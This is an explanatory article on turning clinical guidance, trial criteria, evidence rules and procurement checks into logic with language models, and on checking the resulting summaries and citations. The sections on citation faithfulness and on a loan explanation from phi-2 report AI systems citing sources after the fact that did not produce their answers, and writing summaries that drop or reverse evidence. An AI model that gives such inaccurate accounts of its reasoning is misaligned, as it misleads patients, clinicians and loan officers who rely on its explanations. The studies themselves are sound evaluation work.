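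A rule may also depend on text elsewhere. A protocol might define "adequate contraception" in an appendix, or an amendment might lower the eGFR limit from 45 to 40. The formula must then include the definition and the date that determines which limit applies, which might be the day the patient consented or the day of the blood test. Guidelines also change. NICE published its guideline on recognising suspected cancer in 2015 and updated it in 2026, so anyone who had converted the old text would have to check the rules again.

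Even recent models struggle to find all the relevant rules. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models real rule documents from six fields, including tax and procurement, and asked questions about invented cases. The average case involved nine rules, with links such as exceptions, overrides and time limits. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 55.3 out of 100. In 54.9% of its failures, the first decisive error was choosing the wrong set of rules. On tax cases, models tended to miss supporting rules, such as those that set the tax year. The average score across models fell from 76.5 when a case needed at most three rules to 23.6 when it needed fourteen or more.

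These models applied the rules themselves without writing formulas, but anyone who formalises a statute also has to find its exceptions first. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra, the model they used to build the cases.

### How the NICE conversion worked

Gupta and colleagues convert cancer guidance into logic in three steps. One recommendation in the guidance is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have weight loss and any of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or diarrhoea.

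1. The language model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists the medical terms, such as "CT", "weight loss" and "back pain".
2. It chooses predicates for them, such as one for having a symptom and one for considering a scan.
3. It writes the rule using those terms and predicates.

In first-order notation, the result is:

**Age(p) ≥ 60 ∧ Has(p, weight loss) ∧ (Has(p, back pain) ∨ Has(p, diarrhoea) ∨ …) → ConsiderUrgentCT(p)**

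Each step produces a list that people can read, so a clinician can correct a badly chosen predicate before the model uses it in dozens of rules.

Three clinicians compared every rule with the original recommendation. The worked examples in the prompts all came from the pancreatic cancer guidance. The method did worse on lung cancer, where the clinicians judged about 55% of the translations correct. Writing the rules in a single step did about as well, at 58%, but left more recommendations without a rule.

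Some of the failures involved the order of events. The recommendation "Offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct" describes two actions, but the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate one. Other recommendations aren't about individual patients, such as the advice that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to PET-CT scanning.

When the researchers ran the pancreatic rules on the 20 patient descriptions, an average of 89% of the system's recommendations were right, but it made only 77% of the recommendations it should have. They attributed most of the errors to patient facts that the language model missed or added, not to the rules. The descriptions triggered only about 64% of the rules, so this test couldn't reveal errors in the rest.

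### Checking a formula against the text

Asking three clinicians to check every rule is expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. One obstacle is that a sentence may have several correct translations into logic. "Every student read a book" could mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites a human audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

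Their program uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible readings of a sentence. A solver then checks whether a language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If R is a reading and F is the formula, the solver looks for a situation that makes this true:

**¬(R ↔ F)**

"Unsat" means that no such situation exists, so R and F always agree.

Clark and Katz tested the program on 2,000 long sentences, half paired with a correct formula and half with a formula containing one deliberate error, and it sorted all of them correctly. They also used three language models as judges, the best of which accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. These were small models from 2024, so stronger ones would probably do better, but a model's approval alone is weak evidence that a formula is right.

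The program handles only a restricted part of English, and it can accept a reading that the grammar allows but few people would intend. For example, it could take "some patient does not tolerate the drug" to mean that no patient tolerates it. Someone still has to choose between the readings of a clinical protocol, ideally by asking whoever wrote it.

A wrong formula can claim too much or too little. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) tests for both by deriving statements that a correct formula must imply and others that it must not imply. One example is a mistranslation of "Holding companies hold several companies" as "every holding company holds every company". It still scored 0.94 out of 1 on a similarity measure that compares formulas as graphs.

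Without its 28-day limit, the trial rule accepts a year-old blood test, so it can count patients as eligible who are not. We can also no longer infer from eligibility that a patient had a recent test.

Suo and Emami's method needs a correct formula for comparison, which nobody has for a newly converted guideline. But a reviewer could borrow the idea by inventing, for each condition in the rule, a patient who fails only that condition, then checking that the rule excludes that patient. Suo and Emami also cite a finding that leading models translate sentences with over 90% accuracy when the predicates are fixed in advance, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in choosing the predicates.

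### From records to factor values

Notes often mention a condition without stating that the patient has it. A search for "warfarin" in one patient's file might find:

- "Warfarin stopped 2 February."
- "No warfarin or other anticoagulants."
- "Father on warfarin."
- "Consider warfarin if the clot recurs."

None of these shows that the patient takes warfarin. Only "No warfarin or other anticoagulants" shows that the patient takes no anticoagulant, and only as of the date of that note.

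Dates are often vague. SatIR, the trial-search system, handles this by giving each fact two time windows, as Stanford's *Constraint Semantic Parsing* explains. The "may hold" window covers the period when the fact could be true, and the "must hold" window covers only the period when it is definitely true. Suppose a letter records that a patient began a three-month course of warfarin "in March". If the patient finishes the course, they could be taking warfarin at any time from 1 March to the end of June, but are certain to be taking it only from 31 March to the end of May.

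SatIR uses the wider window for requirements and the narrower one for exclusions. A trial that excludes anyone taking warfarin on 15 June would therefore stay in this patient's search results. This suits a search tool, because a doctor can review the doubtful cases later, but it would be dangerous as the last check before treatment.

Records can also contradict each other. Suppose one document gives an eGFR of 52 and another gives 38 for the same blood test. If a system enters both as facts, the solver returns "unsat" whatever the rule requires, because both can't be true. A system that treats "unsat" as "ineligible" would then refuse a patient because the records conflict. Running the solver on the facts alone, before adding the rule, would expose the conflict. The hospital also needs a policy for resolving it, such as preferring the laboratory's own report to a figure quoted in a letter.

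### "Not recorded" and "false"

Suppose the patient's eGFR is 52, so that eligibility depends on the missing medication list. In an *open-world* reading, a fact missing from the file is unknown. In a *closed-world* reading, it is false. The closed-world result can depend on how someone happened to phrase the predicate:

| Predicate | What the rule requires | Closed-world value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
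| "takes an anticoagulant" | false | false | eligible |
| "takes no anticoagulant" | true | false | not eligible |

Both versions express the same requirement, and the file is the same. In an open-world reading, the value is unknown either way.

The rules that Gupta and colleagues generated use a closed-world reading, which treats anything not stated as false. The guidance offers a particular CT scan to people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice, and in the program "no jaundice" means that the patient facts don't include jaundice. One of the 20 test descriptions, of a 63-year-old man with abdominal pain, diabetes and a mass in the pancreas, doesn't mention jaundice, so the program would treat him as not having it. That is a sensible guess, since a doctor would probably have recorded jaundice, but the researchers warn that real health records may be incomplete. They want clinicians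 to check that the system distinguishes absent, unknown and explicitly negated conditions.

A closed-world reading is safer when the source is known to be complete. If a pharmacist confirms that a list contains all the patient's medicines, the system can add:

**∀m(Takes(p, m) → OnList(p, m))**

If a patient's medicine list is treated as complete, it follows that the patient takes no medicine that isn't on it. If the list is missing, that conclusion can't be drawn. The distinction matters in practice because, in VERDICT's error analysis, missing facts caused about three times as many disagreements as mistakes in translating the criteria did.

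### The hearsay system and its paired predicates

Asking separately about a fact and its opposite is one way to keep "unknown" apart from "false". If the answers to "takes an anticoagulant" and "takes no anticoagulant" are both no, the records don't settle the matter. If both are yes, the records conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak used such pairs in their hearsay system to make the language model consider both sides. Their rule is:

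**IsHearsay(s, l) ↔ IsStatement(s) ∧ OutOfCourt(s) ∧ ∃a(HasAssertion(s, a) ∧ IntroducedFor(s, l) ∧ ProvesTruth(s, l))**

Here, s is the statement, l is the disputed issue, and a is the claim that the statement conveys. In the item about Martin's nod, s is the nod, l is whether Martin punched James, and a is the claim that he did. The model gives a reason for each predicate. For example, IsStatement is true because Martin was deliberately answering a question, and OutOfCourt is true because he was responding to an officer at the scene. All five predicates are true, so the solver classifies the nod as hearsay.

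ProvesTruth is often the hard part. In another test item, Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary robbed the bank, and the issue is whether Arthur knew English. Whether Mary robbed the bank doesn't matter to that issue, so ProvesTruth is false and the statement isn't hearsay.

The formula omits an exclusion in Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it against them. This exclusion would apply if prosecutors used the nod against Martin at his own trial. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that computer scientists, not lawyers, wrote their definitions.

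The pairs helped some models and not others. The table gives F1 scores on the hearsay items:

| Model | Worked examples only | Rule and solver, no pairs | Rule and solver, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.929 |
| o3-mini | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.734 | 0.651 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.697 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.701 |

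The paper reports a score of 0.867 for o3-mini with pairs, but the precision and recall printed beside it, 0.821 and 0.780, give a score of 0.80. Only o1 and o3-mini did better with the full system than with a few worked examples. Without pairs, Llama found every case of hearsay, but more than half the items it labelled as hearsay were not.

A follow-up with eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reversed the finding about pairs. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested three tasks: hearsay, clinical trial eligibility, and whether a scientific text describes applying a method to a task. The average F1 scores were:

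| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 75.2% |
| Rule applied by a program, no pairs | 79.8% |
| Rule applied by a program, with pairs | 74.8% |
| Same predicates without pairs, but the model decides the outcome | 70.1% |

Paired questions lowered the average by 5 points, and by 10.3 points on trial eligibility. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that newer models may be less likely to overlook the negative side, while the extra questions give them more chances to make mistakes. A single question with three answers, "true", "false" and "not documented", might be simpler, but they didn't test one.

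### The procurement system and its stored passages

Haufe and Stolzenburg also have a language model assess each predicate separately, but their system keeps the relevant passages with each one. It splits a supplier's document into overlapping passages and searches for those most relevant to each of eight properties, such as a validity period, payment terms or signs that the document is really an invoice. In the most accurate version that uses a language model, the model rates each property as absent, partly present or clearly present, reviews its rating, and reports its confidence. The system uses that confidence as the truth value, so a score of 0.7 reflects the model's reported confidence, not how fully the document meets the condition.

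A closed-world reading makes more sense here than in the hospital, where a patient may be taking a medicine that their file never mentions. If an offer number doesn't appear anywhere in a document, the document doesn't have one, unless the scan is unreadable.

The system decides that a document is a valid offer if it has enough typical signs of an offer and not too many signs of being something else. Training on labelled documents sets how much some signs count and how high the overall score must be. The system also reports how well the result fits six readable rules, such as "a clear validity period and payment terms → valid offer". It calculates those figures from the same score that decides the outcome, so the rules describe the decision but don't produce it. A summary that cited one of them as the reason would have the same problem as Hospital B's letter.

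The best version with language-model predicates had an F1 score of 0.874. A version that learned the predicates directly from the documents' words reached 0.899, but it didn't have the same link from each predicate to a passage. The gap is small compared with the variation between test runs, so storing passages may reduce accuracy only slightly. These results don't show whether a stored passage supports its score.

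### How errors accumulate

Suppose a rule needs ten factors and a model reads each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

**0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74**

About one case in four therefore has at least one wrong value. At 99% accuracy per factor, the figure would be about one in ten. Real errors aren't fully independent. For example, a letter in the wrong patient's file could make several factors wrong at once.

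Preparing the rule also introduces errors. Stanford's tests of SatIR measured four of the steps that turn trial criteria into logic. Spelling out abbreviations captured 94.4% of what it should have, making the logic explicit 94.5%, splitting up requirements 92.5%, and matching terms to a standard medical vocabulary 96.5%. If the misses were independent and nothing corrected them, about 80% of the material would survive all four steps. SatIR runs checks between some of the steps to reduce these losses.

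A wrong factor doesn't always change the outcome. Suppose the rule joins ten yes-or-no conditions with "and", and the model again reads each one correctly 97% of the time:

| Patient's true situation | Chance of a wrong outcome |
|---|---|
| Meets all ten conditions | 26% |
| Fails one condition | 2.3% |
| Fails two conditions | 0.07% |

When a rule requires all ten conditions, a single reading error is enough to refuse a patient who meets them all. To accept a patient who fails one condition, the model has to misread that condition and read the other nine correctly, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.023. Reading errors therefore mostly turn away people who qualify. If any one of the ten conditions were enough to qualify, errors would mostly accept people who don't.

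The explanation can be wrong even when the outcome is right, for example if the model misses the warfarin in the file of a patient whose eGFR is also too low. For patients who fail two conditions, the outcome is almost always right, but one file in four contains a wrong factor that could mislead someone about what needs to change.

### Words with unclear edges

Some factors are difficult because the word itself doesn't settle the case. In a 1958 article, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. It clearly forbids a car, but what about bicycles, roller skates or a toy car? Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where someone has to decide whether the word should apply. He later called this feature of language *open texture*. In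 logic, the rule is simple:

**∀x(Vehicle(x) → ¬AllowedInPark(x))**

Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled." If someone sets Vehicle(skates) to true, it validly follows that skates aren't allowed, but the derivation gives no reason for calling skates a vehicle.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to keep out memorials.

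A medical protocol might similarly exclude patients with "severe" heart failure. If the logic encodes "severe" as a single predicate, the summary "You are not eligible because your heart failure is severe" would be faithful to the derivation. But it would leave out why the heart failure was judged severe, which the patient may want to know and the explanation should include.

The trial-eligibility task in Sadowski and Chudziak's follow-up is an extreme case because it left the program very little to work out. The system had to decide whether a statement about who can join a trial follows from the trial's criteria, and one of the predicates was "follows from premise", which is almost the whole question. Even so, applying the rule by program scored about 20 points higher than letting the model decide from its own answers. The program probably helped by preventing the model from contradicting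 an answer it had already given, since the logic was too simple to explain the gain.

One reply is that naming a predicate at least shows where the judgement is, which a bare "not suitable for this trial" does not. If the factor table lists "severe heart failure: true" next to the passage "breathless when getting dressed", a doctor can question that judgement without rechecking the kidney result. An auditor can also collect every case where that value was true and check whether the system applied "severe" consistently.

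This reply works best when the predicate is narrow. The protocol could replace "severe" with class III or IV on the New York Heart Association's scale, which grades heart failure by how much it limits physical activity. Someone would still have to judge whether a patient's limitation is "marked", as class III requires, but that is a more specific question. A numerical threshold would leave less to judgement, but it would also decide in advance cases that nobody had thought about.

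For some decisions, no rule of this kind exists. Sadowski and Chudziak also tried their method on diagnosing upper respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. The rule-based system had an F1 score of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for language models given a few worked examples. The rule-based system had identified the symptoms correctly, so a misdiagnosed patient could have checked every factor and found nothing to correct.

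## What a citation to a source record does and does not show

A factor table gives the passage behind each value, and the summary turns those passages into citations. Anyone who doubts that the 61-year-old patient's eGFR was 38 can open the laboratory report of 9 March and look. That settles less than it seems to, because a citation can fail in at least five ways:

| Question | A citation that fails |
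|---|---|
| Does the passage exist? | "eGFR 38 (kidney clinic letter, 11 March)", but the file holds no such letter |
| Does it support the statement? | "Takes no anticoagulant (oncology letter, 4 March)", but the letter says only that the patient has had no bleeding |
| Did the system rely on it? | "eGFR 38 (laboratory report, 9 March)", but the model took the number from a nurse's note and found the report afterwards |
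| Did the summary leave out contrary passages? | "eGFR 38 (laboratory report, 9 March)", but a report of 23 March in the same file gives 52 |
| Is the record right? | "eGFR 38 (laboratory report, 9 March)", but the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples |

Three of the rows cite the same laboratory report, and opening it would confirm the number each time. In the row where a later test gives 52, the 9 March result of 38 is still correct, but the patient now meets the kidney requirement.

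### Existence and support

The existence of a cited record is the easiest thing to check. A case file is a fixed set of documents, so a program can look up each cited document and search it for the quoted words. A search of the medical literature isn't limited to a fixed set. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports a test on four cardiology topics in which no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all after the eleventh item in a list.

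A citation can point to a real source that does not support the statement citing it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, describes an earlier study, SourceCheckup, which compared the medical statements in language models' answers with the sources they cited. A working link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even when the model had searched for sources before answering.

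Checking support by hand is slow, so developers often automate it. A program splits the text into single claims, pairs each claim with its cited passage and scores the pair. The simplest score is word overlap:

**overlap = words that appear in both texts ÷ different words in the two texts together**

The passage "The patient takes an anticoagulant" contradicts the claim "The patient takes no anticoagulant", but its word-overlap score is 0.67 because the two sentences share four of their six distinct words. The passage "Not on any blood thinners" supports the claim but scores 0 because it shares no words with it.

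Other scorers are designed to compare meaning. Some turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. BERTScore does this word by word. *Entailment models*, trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled, estimate how likely the claim is to follow from the passage. A developer can also ask a language model to judge the claim against the passage.

Two totals then describe the whole text:

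**citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations**

**citation recall = statements that their citations support ÷ all statements**

Both count only what the text contains. A one-sentence summary with one good citation gets 100% on each, whatever it leaves out.

These scorers are less interchangeable than people often assume. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight of them with human judgments of whether cited evidence supported a generated sentence. The 1,610 examples came from four datasets. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four of the scorers did as follows on two of the datasets:

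| Scorer | Short claims | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 |
| General entailment model | 0.904 | 0.531 |
| MiniCheck, built for checking support | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The best scorer for short claims, an entailment model, performed close to chance on one set of long answers but came first on another, so length alone doesn't explain the poor result. None of the eight scorers stayed within the margin of error of the best result on all four datasets.

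Past results were also not a reliable guide to choosing a scorer. Choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets gave an AUROC 0.172 lower than the best choice for the new one. Using MiniCheck every time gave an AUROC 0.044 lower than the best choice. A language model as judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and could give different scores on different runs. All four datasets consist of answers to questions, so a hospital would probably have to label some of its own citations by hand before trusting any of these scorers on patient files.

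Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied citations on a much larger scale. They asked ten language models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They then downloaded the cited pages and had another language model grade 761,495 citations. The grader agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200.

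In 30.6% of the citations, the sentence misreported its source, usually because the source didn't contain the claim. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models with less of one fault tended to have more of the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%, though newer models have since replaced these two.

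Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited pages, and they treat their rates as lower bounds because the missing pages were mostly forums. This is reasonable for suitability but less clearly so for distortion, since a model doesn't necessarily misquote forums more often than government sites.

These rates don't apply to a case file, where the system doesn't have to search the web. But a file also has better and worse sources for the same fact, such as a laboratory's own report and a clinic letter that quotes it.

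### Whether the system relied on the passage

A passage can support a statement and have played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

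Checks of support cover only the second condition. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may take the answer from the document, or it may generate the answer from its training and then look for a document that matches. The output has the same sentence and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalisation*.

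Because the output looks the same, the proposed tests change the input. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or the way the model reaches it. If adding irrelevant text leaves the answer the same, the citation should stay the same too.

They ran the second test on Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to give cited answers:

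1. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four word pieces long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the same question again.
4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage.

When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

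The experiment had no control run without planting. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. The model had cited all of these before planting, so the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterward does not show that planting caused the citations.

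For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was essentially zero, and planting made the model cite them for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set of web questions. The control made no difference for these passages, so it can't explain the drop from 57%. The drop is probably due to the different model, the stricter answer format and counting every case, including those where the phrase didn't reappear.

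In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

This shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a source, but not where the model got its answer, which may well have come from the Ledger article both times. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model relied on the source it cited either, since it could answer from memory and then choose its citation carefully.

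Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. Two of them chose citations about as unfaithfully as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The model's internal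 representation of the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that the model may choose its citations through a process that runs alongside the one that forms the answer.

This finding comes from one small model answering one-fact questions, so larger models may work differently. If larger models do match names, that method would work poorly on a patient's file, where most documents name the same patient and the same few medicines.

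The design with a solver avoids part of this problem, because the summary can copy its citations from the factor table instead of choosing new ones. But each value may still have come from somewhere other than the passage cited beside it. A private patient's eGFR can't come from the model's training, so the more likely alternative is another document in the file. A hospital could test for this by changing the eGFR from 38 to 52 in a copy of the laboratory report and running the extraction again. If the extracted value is still 38, it didn't come from that report.

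### What reviewers have found in summaries of records

The most direct evidence on cited summaries comes from Duke University's hospitals. Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to the original text, and reported the results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Twenty staff from seven specialties each worked through ten cases, five with Scout and five without. They were told to verify the tool's output, and averaged 6.0 minutes per case with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior physicians who didn't know which cases had used Scout rated the accuracy of both sets about the same. The trial doesn't show how much the citations contributed, because nobody used a version of Scout without them.

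The researchers also checked every claim in Scout's output for five patients. Of 187 claims, six (about 3%) lacked proper support. Two of the six were true but had no adequate citation. The others included facts from old notes that newer notes contradicted, the same fault as citing the eGFR of 38 after a later test gave 52. An automatic judge, GPT-4.1, had flagged 17 claims, including all six, but the other 11 flags were wrong.

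That matters for larger studies that rely on automatic judges. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a similar tool at Stanford's hospitals. An automatic check of 719 summaries from routine use found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. In an earlier sample, typical mistakes included putting events in the wrong order, confusing numbers and misstating who had done something. If Stanford's judge raised false alarms as often as Duke's did, the true average would be closer to 0.8, but that correction is based on only five patients.

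In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch hospital had clinicians compare 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from a language model. They rated both kinds about equally correct but found the model's less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

Outside medicine, the UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots in 2024. Technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who used the remaining summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. In a sample check, their decisions were similar in quality to those of officials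 without the tool.

The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result, and 23% of survey respondents (about six of only 26) weren't fully confident in the information.

The finding on decision quality applies to summaries that specialists had already screened. The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister Alex Norris said in his written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and he pointed to routine quality checks on interviews and decisions. He didn't mention anyone reviewing each summary before use.

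Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials don't have to check the summary against the original material. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool. The objection and the minister's statement can both be true, since an official can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line, which would be slow without references.

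### Why omissions are harder to catch

A citation makes a stated fact easier to check because it shows the reader where to look. A reader can check ten cited facts by opening ten passages, but has to go through the rest of the file to check that nothing important is missing. In the 5,000 hospital stays studied by Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) in *OmitEHR*, the notes averaged about 580 sentences per stay.

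Some true statements have no passage to cite. For example, the summary for the 61-year-old patient says that the file has no medication list. A reader can confirm that only by checking the whole file.

Lin and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which omissions were the most common fault. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries and reported 46 omissions and five invented facts. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) reviewed summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries GPT-4 wrote, 47% left something out and 42% contained something invented.

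Automatic judges have more trouble detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made copies in which they deleted, added or altered a fact. They then had language models score each version against the transcript. Across eight judge setups, the models scored the changed copy lower than the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been deleted, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

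Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission gives the judge no text to examine. Rewording the question and taking votes barely helped. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, but one version of this method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones.

People vary widely at the same task. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read summaries with the source text open and marked important sentences that the summaries left out. They found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions the researchers had identified.

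OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' program, learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. It picks the 100 sentences in a patient's notes that a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the new summary covers each one. In a test on summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 25 hospital stays, two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each summary. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 real omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a similar system that used a language model to judge importance.

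A recommendation based on a rule has an advantage here because the rule already lists the factors to check. A program can search the file for each factor and show every passage about it. For kidney function, this would bring up the report of 23 March with the eGFR of 52. The search won't find relevant passages about factors outside the rule, such as a note that the patient no longer wants to join the trial.

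### Whether the record is right

Even a complete set of citations shows only what the records contain. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half the discrepancies were missing facts, some of which a short note can reasonably leave out. Other discrepancies changed the meaning. For example, one clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

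Structured data has errors too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compares a model's output with data that staff at a radiotherapy department had entered routinely. A manual review of the test data found that about 7.5% of the staff's entries didn't match the reviewed values, so some of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the staff's data.

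A second citation helps only if the second record is independent of the first. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and the oncologist copied the result of 38 into a letter, the summary could cite both the laboratory report and the letter and still be wrong. An earlier result of 55 in the same file might make a doctor suspicious, and a new blood test could show whether the 38 was a mistake.

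## Whether the written summary says what the logic says

Suppose the rule, the factor values and the citations for the 61-year-old patient are all correct, and the solver has returned "not eligible" because an eGFR of 38 is below 45. A language model then has to translate that result from logic back into English, and it can introduce an error at this step.

VERDICT's guarantee, a theorem in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, covers the decision, the solver's trace, the assumptions and the pivotal conditions, but not the sentences that a language model writes from them. The clinician who preferred VERDICT's rationales rated them on qualities such as coherence and traceability to the chart, not on agreement with the solver's output.

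### Ways to misreport a correct derivation

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What the logic contains |
|---|---|---|
| A reason added | "The patient is ineligible because of their age and kidney function." | The patient meets the age requirement |
| A direction reversed | "The patient's stage IV cancer counts against them." | The trial requires stage IV cancer |
| An assumption dropped | "The patient will be eligible if their eGFR reaches 45." | This holds only if they take no anticoagulant, which nobody has checked |
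| "And" turned into "or" | "The trial admits patients who have an eGFR of at least 45 or take no anticoagulant." | The trial requires both |
| A decisive reason played down | "Kidney function was one of several considerations." | The low eGFR settles the outcome whatever else is true |

Every fact in these sentences comes from the protocol or the file, so none looks invented, but the sentences could still mislead the patient. Someone who believes their age counted against them may never reapply, and someone who reads the "or" sentence may think a medication list is all they need.

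The sentence about "several considerations" is true in a sense, since the rule has four conditions, but it suggests that strengths elsewhere could outweigh a low eGFR. A rule that joins its conditions with "and" doesn't allow that, unlike a system that adds up points.

### A credit summary that reversed its evidence

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) documents a case of reversed directions in lending. The system it describes predicts whether a borrower will default by combining the outputs of five models, rather than by applying a rule. Two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, then estimate how far each factor pushed the prediction up or down. These signed numbers are called *feature attributions*. Microsoft's language model phi-2 wrote the explanation of the prediction from a prompt containing the four largest attributions.

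The audited applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The system estimated a 94% probability of default.

| Factor | Attribution | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | raised risk (+0.3297) | not mentioned |
| Renting | raised risk | raised risk |
| Venture loan | lowered risk (−0.0720) | raised risk |
| Income | lowered risk (−0.0569) | raised risk |
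| Age | lowered risk (−0.0092) | raised risk |

The text left out the loan size, which had about three times the influence of any other factor, and it presented three risk-reducing factors as risks. But it was fluent and got the overall risk level right, so a loan officer might well have accepted it.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model fell back on general beliefs about credit, such as that ventures are speculative and young borrowers are risky. That fits two of the three reversals but not the one for income, since most people would expect a high income to lower the risk.

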